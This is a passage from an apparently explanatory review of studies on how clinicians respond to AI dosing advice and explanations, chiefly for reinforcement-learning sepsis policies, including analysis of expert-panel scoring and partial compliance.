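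The remaining explanation ranked the five patient features, such as blood pressure or lactate, that contributed most to the recommendation. Feature-based explanations are the most familiar kind in medical AI, and both experiments with the real AI Clinician used them. One way to compute them is to change a measurement slightly and see whether the dose changes, but the AI Clinician gives every patient in a state the same dose, so a small change usually has no effect.

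### Reasons for the group, not for the dose

The researchers in both experiments got around this by explaining why the system had put a patient in a particular state, though they used different methods.

The AI Clinician puts each patient in the state whose centre is nearest. If $x_j$ is the patient's value for measurement $j$ and $c_j$ is the average for the state, both on a common scale, the squared distance to the centre is

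$$d^2=\sum_j (x_j-c_j)^2$$

For the 86-doctor experiment, Nagendran and colleagues (2023) ranked a patient's measurements by how close each was to the centre of the patient's state, and showed doctors the five closest. The idea was that the policy's treatment best suits the typical patient in a state, so the list should show in what ways this patient is typical.

This can produce odd lists. Suppose the woman's blood sodium is 139 and the average for her state is also 139. Sodium then goes to the top of the list, even though patients in hundreds of other states have normal sodium too. Her raised lactate may be the main difference between her and those patients, but it could miss the list if it is a little above the state's average. Several doctors said the listed variables didn't seem physiologically plausible, and the ranking method may be part of the reason.

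For the 24-clinician study, Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model for each of the 750 states to predict whether a patient belonged to it. They then calculated Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing credit among contributors. A measurement's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction from adding that measurement, taken over every possible order of adding all the measurements.

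For example, suppose the model uses only blood pressure and lactate, and starts with a near-zero probability that the woman belongs to her state. Her blood pressure alone raises it to 10%, her lactate alone to 20%, and the two together to 60%. Blood pressure adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25 points. Lactate adds 20 or 50, so its value is 35. If the model also used sodium, a normal level would score close to zero, because it hardly separates this state from the others. Shapley values are therefore the better method for explaining the grouping.

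But neither method uses the recommended dose. If a programming error made the system recommend the worst treatment in every state instead of the best, both lists would stay the same, so a doctor could not use them to find a flaw in the dose.

Some clinicians noticed that the chart didn't explain why the system recommended a treatment. One attending had assumed that a recommendation was based on the pressure in the central veins, saw blood urea nitrogen (a measure of kidney function) on the chart instead, and spent effort guessing at the connection. Another asked why a low urea would be a reason to start fluids rather than vasopressors, and went against the advice. The system had used urea to help place the patient in a state, then based the dose on what had happened to earlier patients in that state.

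Sivaraman and colleagues write that methods for explaining reinforcement learning itself generally need either a different way of training the policy or an accurate model of how patients change over time.

### What the explanations changed

In the 86-doctor experiment, explained advice shifted doses no more than plain advice. The average shift in fluid was 85 ml an hour with an explanation and 90 without one, and the shift in vasopressor was the same either way. Doctors spent only about four seconds longer on a patient when they saw an explanation, so they can't have studied the explanations for long. Trainees rated the explanations' usefulness at 2.22 out of 5 and senior doctors at 1.97. Doctors who rated them higher did not prescribe closer to the explained doses.

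Nagendran and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The recommended dose alone may already have had as much influence as any advice could, or the explanation may have been too basic to persuade anyone. Doctors making one demanding decision after another may also have settled early into a habit of using or ignoring the explanations.

The explanations could still have helped even though the average shift didn't change. If they had raised the shift to 120 ml for good recommendations and cut it to 50 ml for an equal number of bad ones, the average would still be 85 ml. The experiment couldn't detect this pattern because nobody had classified the doses as good or bad. The pattern is unlikely, though, because the lists contained no information about the dose.

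In the 24-clinician study, participants rated the AI's usefulness 0.83 points higher with the feature chart than with text alone, and its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher, both on seven-point scales. But they fully agreed with the system 42% of the time, and this rate was about the same with every display.

Every participant saw plain text first, then the feature chart, then a chart that ranked five treatments by Q-value, so some of the higher ratings could come from growing familiarity with the system. Familiarity probably doesn't explain all of them, because the ranked chart came last and improved the ratings less than the feature chart did. Still, one attending found the ranked chart's comparison of outcomes the most convincing reason to change a decision. That chart comes closer than anything else in the two experiments to explaining the dose itself, but it didn't raise concordance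 either.

Explanations also had drawbacks. Clinicians rated cases 1.08 points harder with the ranked treatments than with no AI. Sivaraman and colleagues think the charts gave them more to consider, especially when the charts didn't fit their view of the patient. In the 228-physician experiment, too, more detailed and less prescriptive output seemed to distract physicians from the patient.

### Where doctors looked

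Of these sepsis experiments, only the simulation compared explanations across doses that the researchers had labelled safe or unsafe. Nagendran and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to count fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations after unsafe advice and 704 after safe advice (p = 0.002). Each explanation drew about 94 fixations after unsafe advice and 75 after safe advice, but this difference was not significant.

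Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommended dose, which seems a little strong. If 94 and 75 are averages per explanation, as they appear to be, the four explanations together account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or nearly a third. A rough test based on the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.1. With only 19 doctors, the study had too little power to rule out a real increase, as Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge.

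The study's design limits its conclusions more than the small sample does. For each patient, the researchers used the same explanations whether the dose was safe or unsafe, because varying their quality would have required more experimental arms. Doctors therefore could not have found a flaw in the explanation for an unsafe dose that was not also in the explanation for a safe one. The experiment could show whether worried doctors turn to an explanation, but not whether a good one would have helped them.

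Festor and colleagues found that doctors didn't look more at the patient's chart or the monitor after unsafe advice either, so there was no outward sign that they were trying to work out what had gone wrong. They may not have needed to, since they had just examined the patient and chosen their own dose. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, probably because of what they already knew.

Doctors who found an explanation more useful did not look at it more, and this was true for all four explanations. Doctors rated explanations in general 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but rated the list of influential past patients only 1.4. Yet they looked at that list 6.1 times as much as its size on the screen would predict, the highest figure of the four. The lowest was 3.3 times, for the ranked features. A list of past patients is mostly text and takes longer to read than a graph, so long looks may reflect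 effort more than interest.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

The clearest test with deliberately wrong advice is *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), in which 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for written patient cases. The researchers invented the recommendations but told participants that each came from a different machine-learning model. A third of the recommendations were wrong, as judged by five specialists who had scored 24 drugs for each patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst).

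Some recommendations came with no explanation, and some came with a placebo, a sentence stating only that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. Others came with four features of the patient's history, or with prescribing rules that two specialists wrote, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient who can't sleep. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without any advice.

| Explanation | Average score with right advice | Average score with wrong advice |
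|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice lowered scores even though the screen always listed four reasonable alternatives below the top recommendation. With patient features, scores fell significantly below the unaided score (p = 0.004). Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations did not solve the problem of wrong advice and can worsen over-reliance.

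The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is much better than for the second. The significant difference is between explained wrong advice and no advice at all. Clinicians scored 0.262 after wrong advice with an explanation and 0.298 after wrong advice without one, but that difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the explanation itself did harm.

Prescribing rules gave the best score when the advice was wrong and barely lowered scores when it was right. These differences could also be due to chance, but they make sense. A rule gives the clinician something to check the drug against, while a feature only repeats part of the patient's history, so the clinician has to work out how it relates to the drug. In *When is accuracy off-target?*, a letter about the experiment, McCradden (2021) took the results as a sign that explainability may not fulfil the role that some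 ethical guidelines give it.

Clinicians more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more useful, but the most familiar group chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity.

### Explanations with random or faulty content

*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), a study in Vienna, tested explanations that contained no real information. Thirty-two physicians estimated 59 critically ill patients' chances of survival, saw an estimate from what they believed was one of two AI systems, and then estimated again. Both systems gave the same predefined estimate for a given patient, but one added a graphic of the most influential factors. Some of the factors were fictional, and the researchers had generated all the values at random.

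The physicians gave estimates with an explanation a median weight of 0.31 and those without one 0.35, not a significant difference (p = 0.115). The explanation was a meaningless graphic, so they were right not to let it sway them, and some had questioned the factors in it. But it had apparently raised their trust. When the researchers asked them months later how much they had trusted each system, those who remembered gave the system that explained its estimates a median of 7 out of 10 and the other one 4. In Shafti and colleagues' experiment on school grades, explanations did make people follow the AI more, but good explanations had no more effect than poor ones.

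The most encouraging result comes from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026). Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, first unaided, then with a recommended dose, then with the dose and an explanation. The recommendations came from a deep-learning model that builds on a system the group had earlier presented as reinforcement learning. Each explanation listed up to ten items, such as a recent blood sugar reading, and how much each raised or lowered the recommended dose. These explanations were about the dose itself, unlike the feature lists in the sepsis studies.

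| What clinicians saw | Average distance from specialists' dose (units) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The improvement from no advice to explained advice was significant, mainly because of the less experienced clinicians, but the improvement from plain to explained advice was not significant. Practice alone could have produced these improvements, because every clinician saw the same patients and went through the conditions in the same order, at least a week apart, and the error fell by almost the same amount at each step.

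A smaller test suggests that practice doesn't explain all of the benefit. For ten patients, He and colleagues kept the recommended dose but shuffled the explanation, so that items appeared with the wrong effects. The benefit, measured by a combined score for accuracy and confidence, shrank or turned into harm, especially among junior clinicians. So at least some of them were reading the explanations, and false reasons made them do worse with the same advice.

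This supports the idea that an explanation can influence a dosing decision. But a doctor who judges a dose by its explanation will go wrong whenever one is good and the other is bad. The more dangerous mistake is accepting a bad dose because its explanation is sensible.

The way He and colleagues improved their explanations could produce that combination. Their program fits a simple formula to the insulin model's output and derives the explanation from that formula. After three specialists reviewed the results, the researchers added penalties for items that contradicted medical knowledge, such as citing a rise in blood sugar after a cut in insulin as a reason to give less insulin. The share of items the specialists judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. But the penalties change only the explanation, not the insulin model. If the model lowered the dose for a bad reason, the penalties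 would tend to replace that reason with a medically plausible one, and the doctor would lose the clue that something was wrong.

### Better explanations or better testing

Reviews of medical AI report more benefit from explanations than the sepsis experiments do. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, though they occasionally led clinicians to accept wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones when they saw explanations.

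In medical imaging, the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) found better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies that measured an effect on decisions, and no significant change in four. Some of that benefit may not come from the explanations. In one of the 23, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI that included explanations, but this kind of comparison can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI's answers. Explanations of images are also easier to check than explanations of treatment recommendations. A radiologist can look at the part of an X-ray that a program highlights and see whether anything is wrong there, but a clinician can't tell by looking at a patient whether 0.30 of noradrenaline is better than 0.15.

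Clinicians can also follow explained advice too readily. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), ten clinicians judged whether patients needed hospital admission and followed the AI's advice 86% of the time on average, including in cases where it was wrong. Those cases seem to have been harder, so the clinicians might have made some of the same mistakes without the AI.

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) contrasts the many calls to require explanations in high-risk settings with critics' argument that developers should test systems more rigorously instead. Careful validation is the more direct way to find out whether a system works, and a hospital should prefer a well-tested policy without explanations to an untested one with them. But validation measures how good the advice is on average. A doctor can't learn from it that a particular recommendation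 relies on a faulty blood pressure reading, or that her patient has a leaking heart valve that the system has no record of.

Nagendran and colleagues (2023) raise a harder problem, which is that doctors seem to judge explanations by whether they fit known physiology. If the system has found a pattern that doctors have missed, an accurate explanation may look implausible and lead them to reject good advice, and a better chart won't fix that.

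Explanations are more promising for the narrower task of helping a doctor see when a recommendation has weak support or when she has information the system lacks. For the woman with pneumonia, the screen might show that the recommendation scored almost the same as a very different one, that it is based on ten past patients, and that the system has no data on how well the patient's heart is pumping. A doctor with an ultrasound machine could act on each of those facts without deciding whether the policy reflects something new about sepsis.

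It is not yet known whether explanations help doctors tell good doses from bad ones, because none of the sepsis experiments gave doctors explanations that varied with the quality of the dose. Nagendran and colleagues (2024) describe a six-arm experiment that could test this, in which doctors would see safe and unsafe doses, each with a good explanation, a poor one or none. If the experiment compared only good explanations with none, researchers could mistake a general rise in trust for better judgement. The poor explanations would show whether doctors were responding to an explanation's content or were just reassured to have one.

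## Does the advice lead to better decisions, and in what form?

Doctors can reject dangerous dose recommendations without benefiting from safe ones. Sivaraman and colleagues tested whether advice improves decisions by giving 228 US critical-care physicians complex sepsis cases and comparing their choices with an expert panel's ratings. The physicians made one of the best-rated choices in 47.1% of decisions without advice and 56.3% with a single recommended treatment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

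The model behind the advice ranks treatments by deaths among similar past patients and was not trained with reinforcement learning. But Sivaraman and colleagues tested it on past patients' records with weighted importance sampling, the off-policy method Komorowski and colleagues applied to the AI Clinician.

### Better on average, but not for complex patients

The test covered 6,928 patients who were not in the training data. A policy earned 15 points for a patient who survived and lost 15 for one who died, with small adjustments every four hours as the patient's organs recovered or failed. The model's policy scored 2.97 points more than the treating clinicians' (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61).

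Survival and death are 30 points apart, so a gain of 2.97 points means that about ten more patients per hundred would survive, ignoring the small adjustments and the discount. That is a suspiciously large gain for a program that looks up similar patients. Because patients have about 30 four-hour blocks each on average, a few of them may account for much of the total weight, although the researchers capped the largest weights.

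Sivaraman and colleagues then compared complex patients with the rest, using four definitions of a complex case. Under each definition, a patient counted as complex if at least a fifth of their four-hour blocks met it.

| Definition of a complex case | Share of patients | Model's score minus clinicians' | Change in that advantage compared with other patients | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal results in at least five of eight body systems or test groups | 21.1% | −2.98 | −6.00 | 0.026 |
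| Plausible treatments that differ widely | 39.9% | −1.43 | −4.83 | 0.026 |
| At least four plausible treatments | 15.9% | −1.70 | −4.78 | 0.09 |
| High score for organ failure | 26.3% | 2.37 | −0.14 | 0.94 |

By two of the four definitions of complexity, the model's advantage over clinicians was significantly smaller for complex patients. Its negative scores could be due to chance, so they don't show that it did worse than the clinicians. Severe organ failure alone made almost no difference, so the model seems to have difficulty with patients whose signs conflict or who have several reasonable treatment options.

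The earlier think-aloud study of reasoning cues used the same model and gives an idea of what its weak advice looked like. Sivaraman and colleagues report that for two of the four patients, the AI's top choice was to give neither fluid nor vasopressor, and many fellows disagreed. One fellow objected that a suggested plan would put the patient in "a blood pressure range that's incompatible with life". The model probably gave such advice because most past patients who went without these treatments didn't need them, so few of them died.

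### Six patients and a grid of treatments

For the experiment, the researchers wrote six cases based on real patients, chosen partly by the same definitions of complexity. They added findings from the patients' discharge notes, such as physical examinations and heart scans, so the physicians had information that the model did not.

The physicians chose a plan for the next four hours from 12 basic treatments, which combined four fluid options (diuretics, no fluid, up to a litre, or more than a litre) with three vasopressor options (none, one, or more than one). Each case also offered two to four conditional plans, such as giving less than a litre of fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient didn't respond. The model could recommend only one of the 12 basic treatments, not a conditional plan.

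The five panel members, who had 15 to 22 years' experience, rated the treatments from 1 (harmful) to 7 (helpful) without seeing the model's output. The researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient. One to four treatments per patient qualified. For some patients the highest rating was only 5, so an optimal choice was not necessarily a good one.

The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three forms of advice:

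- a recommended treatment, the one with the lowest death rate among similar patients;
- options to consider, the two or three treatments with the lowest death rates;
- options to avoid, the one to three treatments with the highest death rates.

Each physician treated four patients, with the option of treating two more, and received advice for all but one. The researchers expected the two less direct forms of advice to protect physicians from bad recommendations, because physicians would have to work out more for themselves.

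### The recommended treatment did best, but not clearly better than no advice

| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice significantly changed the odds of an optimal choice compared with no advice. When the advice was the recommended treatment, the odds were 1.69 times the unaided odds (p = 0.077 after correction for the six pairwise comparisons among four groups). Without the correction, the p-value would be about 0.016, so the result is suggestive but could be a chance finding among the six comparisons.

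The only significant difference was between the recommended treatment and the options to avoid (p = 0.002), and the evidence for it is weaker under the analysis the researchers registered before the experiment. That analysis used the panel's full seven-point ratings, which they later replaced with the share of optimal choices, a measure that is easier to interpret. On the registered measure, the p-value for this difference is 0.049, and the odds ratio for the recommended treatment against no advice falls from 1.69 to 1.22 (95% interval 0.89 to 1.67).

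In an analysis that also counted treatments rated 6 or higher as good enough and adjusted for the quality of the advice, clinicians made significantly more good choices when shown the recommended treatment than when given no advice (p = 0.008). This result is more favourable than that of the registered analysis, but it comes from one of several alternative analyses and shouldn't outweigh the registered one.

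The experiment was also too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. The researchers had planned for 250 participants, enough for a good chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.8 or more. An odds ratio of 1.22, if real, might matter to a hospital that treats thousands of patients, but an experiment of this size would usually miss it.

There is better evidence that the recommended treatment did no great harm, which is surprising because only 31.8% of the recommendations were optimal. The advice switched about a fifth of decisions to the model's plan. If those decisions had been only as good as the advice and the rest had not changed in quality, the share of optimal decisions would have fallen from 47.1% to about 44%, but it rose to 56.3%.

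### How poor advice could lead to a better plan

Sivaraman and colleagues explain this by what they call advice adaptation, in which a physician reads a recommendation that conflicts with their own plan, reconsiders the patient, and moves towards the recommendation without accepting all of it. This resembles the negotiation in the 24-clinician study, but here the panel's ratings can be used to assess whether the compromise was good.

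The grid below shows how it could work, using made-up panel ratings of the treatments for the woman with pneumonia.

| | Diuretics | No fluid | Up to 1 litre | More than 1 litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor | 1 | **2** | 3 | 2 |
| One vasopressor | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| More than one | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The model recommends giving the patient no fluid and no vasopressor, a plan rated 2. Her doctor had planned more than a litre of fluid and one vasopressor, rated 4. The doctor thinks stopping the vasopressor would be reckless, but the advice against fluid prompts the doctor to check her lungs again and find that they are wet. The doctor then withholds the fluid and continues the vasopressor, which is the best plan on the grid and only one square away from the model's bad recommendation.

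One of the real cases was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, whose blood pressure was 71/53 after a litre of fluid. Physicians who saw the model's recommendation chose a conditional plan for her 24 percentage points more often than physicians without advice. On the grid, this plan matched the model's on one drug and was one step away on the other. The model could not recommend a conditional vasopressor, so the two plans must have matched on fluid. The physicians had apparently accepted the recommended amount of fluid but replaced the model's firm decision about the vasopressor with one that depended on her response.

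Across all the cases with poor advice, the share of decisions in which physicians chose a neighbouring plan rose from 25.5% without advice to 38.8% when they saw the recommended treatment. When the advice was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. The two changes differed significantly (p < 0.001). In the cases with poor advice, neighbouring plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

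Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that physicians adapted the advice selectively, according to its quality. In the think-aloud study, the advice sometimes prompted useful reasoning. When the AI favoured stopping both fluid and vasopressors for one patient, a surprised fellow looked for an explanation and realised that a sedative might be causing the low blood pressure. Another fellow disagreed with advice against vasopressors for a woman with liver disease and, while working out why she needed them, diagnosed kidney failure caused by the liver disease.

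### Did the physicians recognise poor advice?

Physicians who saw a recommended treatment also chose exactly that treatment more often, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. This counts against selective adaptation, because physicians who could recognise a poor plan well enough to correct it should also have been less willing to adopt it unchanged. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the increase may be unwarranted reliance.

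The rise in neighbouring plans after poor advice could also occur without physicians judging the advice's quality. Suppose that out of 100 physicians without advice, 26 choose a plan next to the model's and 70 choose one further away. If three in ten of each group then move one step towards the model's plan, whatever they think of it, about eight switch from a neighbouring plan to the model's own and 21 switch to a neighbouring plan. That leaves 39 with a neighbouring plan, almost exactly the observed share.

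The same assumption also fails for good advice. It implies that, with 49 physicians starting next to the model's plan and at most 51 starting further away, about as many would move into that adjacent position as out of it, so the share there couldn't fall to 21%. Many of the physicians who were already close must have switched to the model's plan. They may have recognised that it was good, or found it easy to accept because it differed only slightly from their own. The published figures suggest that the recommended treatment was optimal for only two of the six patients, so the result could also reflect something specific to those two.

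The share of optimal choices may have risen simply because physicians followed the advice when they were unsure. In the 24-clinician study, some clinicians deferred to the system mainly in that situation. If the physicians who followed poor advice would have chosen badly anyway, they lost nothing by following it, while those who followed good advice gained. The advice moved 18.8% of all decisions to the model's plan, and that plan would have been optimal for the patient in about a third of them. This alone could raise the share of optimal choices by up to six percentage points, from 47% to 53%, even if no physician adapted the advice.

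The researchers did not ask physicians for a plan before showing the advice, so they could not observe anyone changing one. They inferred that plans had changed by comparing decisions made with and without the advice, an analysis they added after collecting the data. Physicians who saw the recommended treatment were more likely to report that it had made them second-guess their plan (p = 0.019 for the difference between the three forms), which gives the inference some support. But only seven of 158 respondents said in written comments that the AI had made them think harder or reassess the patient.

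The benefit of moving one step also depends on where the best plan is, which in these cases was usually next to the poor recommendation. If a model's recommendations tend to be wrong by two or three steps, a doctor who moves one step towards them may leave a good plan for a mediocre one. Doctors probably do adapt recommendations, since this appears in the interviews as well as the experiment, but these six cases can't show that adapting them generally protects patients from bad advice. A reinforcement-learning system may also make different mistakes, at different distances from the best plan.

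### One treatment or several?

The less direct forms of advice did not protect physicians from bad recommendations as the researchers had hoped. When the advice listed poor options to consider, physicians chose one of them in 17.8% of decisions, compared with 1.8% of decisions made without advice. When it wrongly listed a good treatment among the options to avoid, the share of physicians choosing that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Both results look like ordinary automation bias.

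Several physicians also disliked these forms. One found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence", and 23 said that advice on what not to do was less helpful than advice on what to do. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation takes less effort to understand, which leaves more attention for the patient. That is plausible, but physicians rated all three forms about equally usable, and recommending one treatment was not significantly better than listing options to consider (p = 0.14).

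*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in emergency care. The experiment asked 35 clinicians to decide under time pressure whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians were more likely to decide correctly when they saw both a summary of the patient's data and a recommendation than when they had no AI support, even though the simulated AI was sometimes wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but there was also no significant difference between the summary alone and the summary with a recommendation. Both experiments therefore give some reason to include a direct recommendation, but neither shows that it leads to better decisions than the next best form of support.

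A trial in primary care seems to show the opposite. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) asked 402 US physicians whether to continue a planned treatment or switch in two cases. One patient was due to see a surgeon about a painful hip, and the other had asked for more opioids for back pain. Physicians who saw one alternative switched in 44.0% of decisions, and those who saw two or more switched in 62.1%. In the opioid case, the shares were 30.5% and 56.4%.

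This contradicts a well-known 1995 study by Redelmeier and Shafir, in which adding a second drug cut the share of physicians who chose any drug from 47% to 28%. Altinger and colleagues considered whether their physicians were simply picking at random, since two alternatives give more chances to switch than one. But random choice would have raised the share further with three or four alternatives, and it stayed between 55% and 59%. (They describe the trial as preregistered, but its entry in the trial registry, ANZCTR's *Effect of Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives on Decision-Making in Primary Care Physicians* (2025), is marked as retrospective and dates from 16 months after the physicians took part.)

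The two experiments measured different things. Altinger and colleagues counted how many physicians left the existing plan, and offered only anti-inflammatory drugs they had chosen as appropriate and roughly equivalent, so physicians could not pick a bad drug from a longer list. In the sepsis experiment, the options came from a fallible model, often conflicted with one another, and included some the panel considered poor. A hospital that already knows which treatments are acceptable may do well to list several of them. When a sepsis model is often wrong about complex patients, a longer list also gives doctors more bad plans to choose from.

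A stricter approach is to limit what people can choose. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game about containing a wildfire. An AI scored every possible move, and the program blocked all moves except those that scored close to the best. Apart from a small random boost, it allowed a move $a$ in situation $s$ if

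$$\tilde q(s,a)\ge \tilde q(s,a^*)-\varepsilon$$

Here $\tilde q$ is the AI's score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, $a^*$ is the best-scoring move, and $\varepsilon$ sets how much freedom the player has. The scores can be Q-values. If the woman's two best treatments score 61 and 58 and her worst treatment scores 11, the best two rescale to 1 and 0.94, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 would keep both. A doctor would then see that the two are nearly tied, which a single recommendation would not show.

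With a suitable $\varepsilon$, players did about 30% better than players on their own and slightly better than the AI alone. But that AI was much better at the game than unaided players. In the complex sepsis cases, the panel rated the model worse than unaided physicians, and a program that enforced the model's choices would often have blocked the neighbouring plans that let physicians avoid its poor advice.

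### Can experts judge a policy meant to surpass them?

All the scores in the sepsis experiment depend on the panel, whose members often disagreed. For 28 of the 88 treatments, their ratings differed by more than three points on a seven-point scale, which means that one member expected the treatment to help and another expected it to harm. The panel discussed these treatments, and the researchers settled the ratings by consensus. They used the median rating for the rest.

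The 47.1% for unaided physicians therefore partly reflects disagreement between competent doctors. The physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, and five other experts might have called a different treatment optimal. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that any expert, human or machine, will score low when the reference answers vary, and recommends reporting results separately for cases where the references agree. The same problem arises in diagnosis, where *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) found that experts often differed more from one another than AI models did from the expert consensus.

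Disagreement makes a comparison less precise, but a panel can also be wrong together. If a learned policy has found something doctors have missed, a panel of doctors may mark it as an error. One learned policy, for example, starts vasopressin, a second vasopressor, earlier and more often than doctors usually do. According to CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, starting it that way was linked to 19% lower odds of death in hospital. A panel that preferred the usual timing would rate this policy badly, whether or not it saves lives. (The intensive-care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions in the same article that the study doesn't show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at such decisions.)

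Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that clinicians' opinions are an especially weak standard for judging treatment because clinicians never see how a patient would have fared under a different treatment. They use 5,105 judgements about whether an AI's health answers were factually accurate to illustrate that agreement doesn't establish accuracy. GPT-4.1 agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another, but the judgements are compatible with GPT-4.1 being right every time and the clinicians 78.5% of the time, or with GPT-4.1 being right 66.2% of the time and the clinicians 87.6%.

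They also suspect that experts grade according to guidelines. In another health benchmark, about 86% of the clinical criteria clinicians wrote came directly from guidelines or similar documents, while large studies suggest that doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. A sepsis panel might likewise prefer the plan that is easiest to defend.

A panel can still be useful. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) summarises 2009 work by Kahneman and Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is reliable when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Intensive-care doctors get quick feedback on whether a drug raises blood pressure, but very little on whether a different dose would have kept a patient alive a month later. Their ratings should therefore be more reliable for ruling out plans that would do harm within hours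 than for choosing between two reasonable ones. But the experiment's main measure depended on choosing between reasonable plans, because it counted only the highest-rated treatments as optimal.

The records provide a separate check, with different weaknesses. They suggest that the model lost its advantage in complex cases, and the panel rated most of its recommendations in those cases as less than optimal. That agreement makes the model's poor performance there more believable than either result would alone. The agreement gives weaker support to the claim that physicians with advice did better than physicians without it, because only the panel's ratings are relevant to that comparison.

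Another proposed test is whether clinicians can tell an AI's treatment plan from a real doctor's. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025), a protocol by Gazola, Bishop and colleagues, describes a study that will show 350 critical-care clinicians nine patients each, with a plan from either an AI or the clinicians who treated the patient. If participants can't tell the difference, the researchers will take this as an early sign that the AI is safe and appropriate. This is a sensible check for bizarre advice, but a policy that improved on usual practice by giving vasopressin earlier might fail the test because it was easy to spot.

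## What happens to a learned policy when doctors can override it?

The AI Clinician's policy has an off-policy score of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for doctors' actual treatment, but the 84.5 applies only if doctors follow practically every recommendation. On a real ward, doctors would follow some recommendations, adapt others and ignore the rest, so patients would get a mixture of the learned policy and their doctors' own choices. That mixture could score higher or lower than 84.5, or even lower than 56.9.

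### The mixture

Suppose the system recommends treatment $r$ for a patient in state $s$, and the doctor accepts it with probability $c(s,r)$. Otherwise the doctor chooses for herself. The probability that the patient gets treatment $a$ is then

$$m(a\mid s)=c(s,r)\,\mathbf{1}[a=r]+\big(1-c(s,r)\big)\,d(a\mid s,r)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[a=r]$ equals 1 if $a$ is the recommended treatment and 0 otherwise, and $d(a\mid s,r)$ is the probability that a doctor who doesn't accept the recommendation chooses $a$. We let $d$ depend on $r$ because a recommendation can influence even a doctor who doesn't accept it. For example, a doctor who refuses to triple the noradrenaline may still raise it a little.

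*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) uses a simpler version, in which the probability that doctors accept a recommendation is the same in every state and the doctors' own choices do not change. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), which concerns advice to drivers and similar users, allows any relation between the recommendation and what the person does.

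If there were only one decision to make, the value of the mixture would be easy to work out. Let $q(s,r)$ be the expected reward of the recommended treatment, $u_0(s)$ the average reward of unaided decisions, and $u(s,r)$ the average reward of the choices doctors make after refusing the advice. The gain from showing the advice is

$$c(s,r)\,\big[q(s,r)-u_0(s)\big]+\big(1-c(s,r)\big)\,\big[u(s,r)-u_0(s)\big]$$

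For the woman with pneumonia, the recommended treatment scored 61 and the second-best option, her current treatment, scored 58. If 40% of doctors accept the recommendation and the rest continue her current treatment, the average gain is 0.4 × 3, or 1.2 points.

### Why several decisions are different from one

A sepsis patient needs many decisions, and the Q-values of 61 and 58 assume that doctors will follow the policy in all the later ones. On a ward they will follow the mixture, so the value of a treatment today depends on how often doctors will accept tomorrow's advice:

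$$Q^m(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s')+\gamma V^m(s')\big]$$

$$V^m(s)=c(s,r)\,Q^m(s,r)+\big(1-c(s,r)\big)\sum_a d(a\mid s,r)\,Q^m(s,a)$$

Few patients would stay on the policy for long. Even if doctors gave the recommended treatment in 90% of four-hour blocks, with each block independent of the others, only about 23% of patients would get it for 14 blocks in a row.

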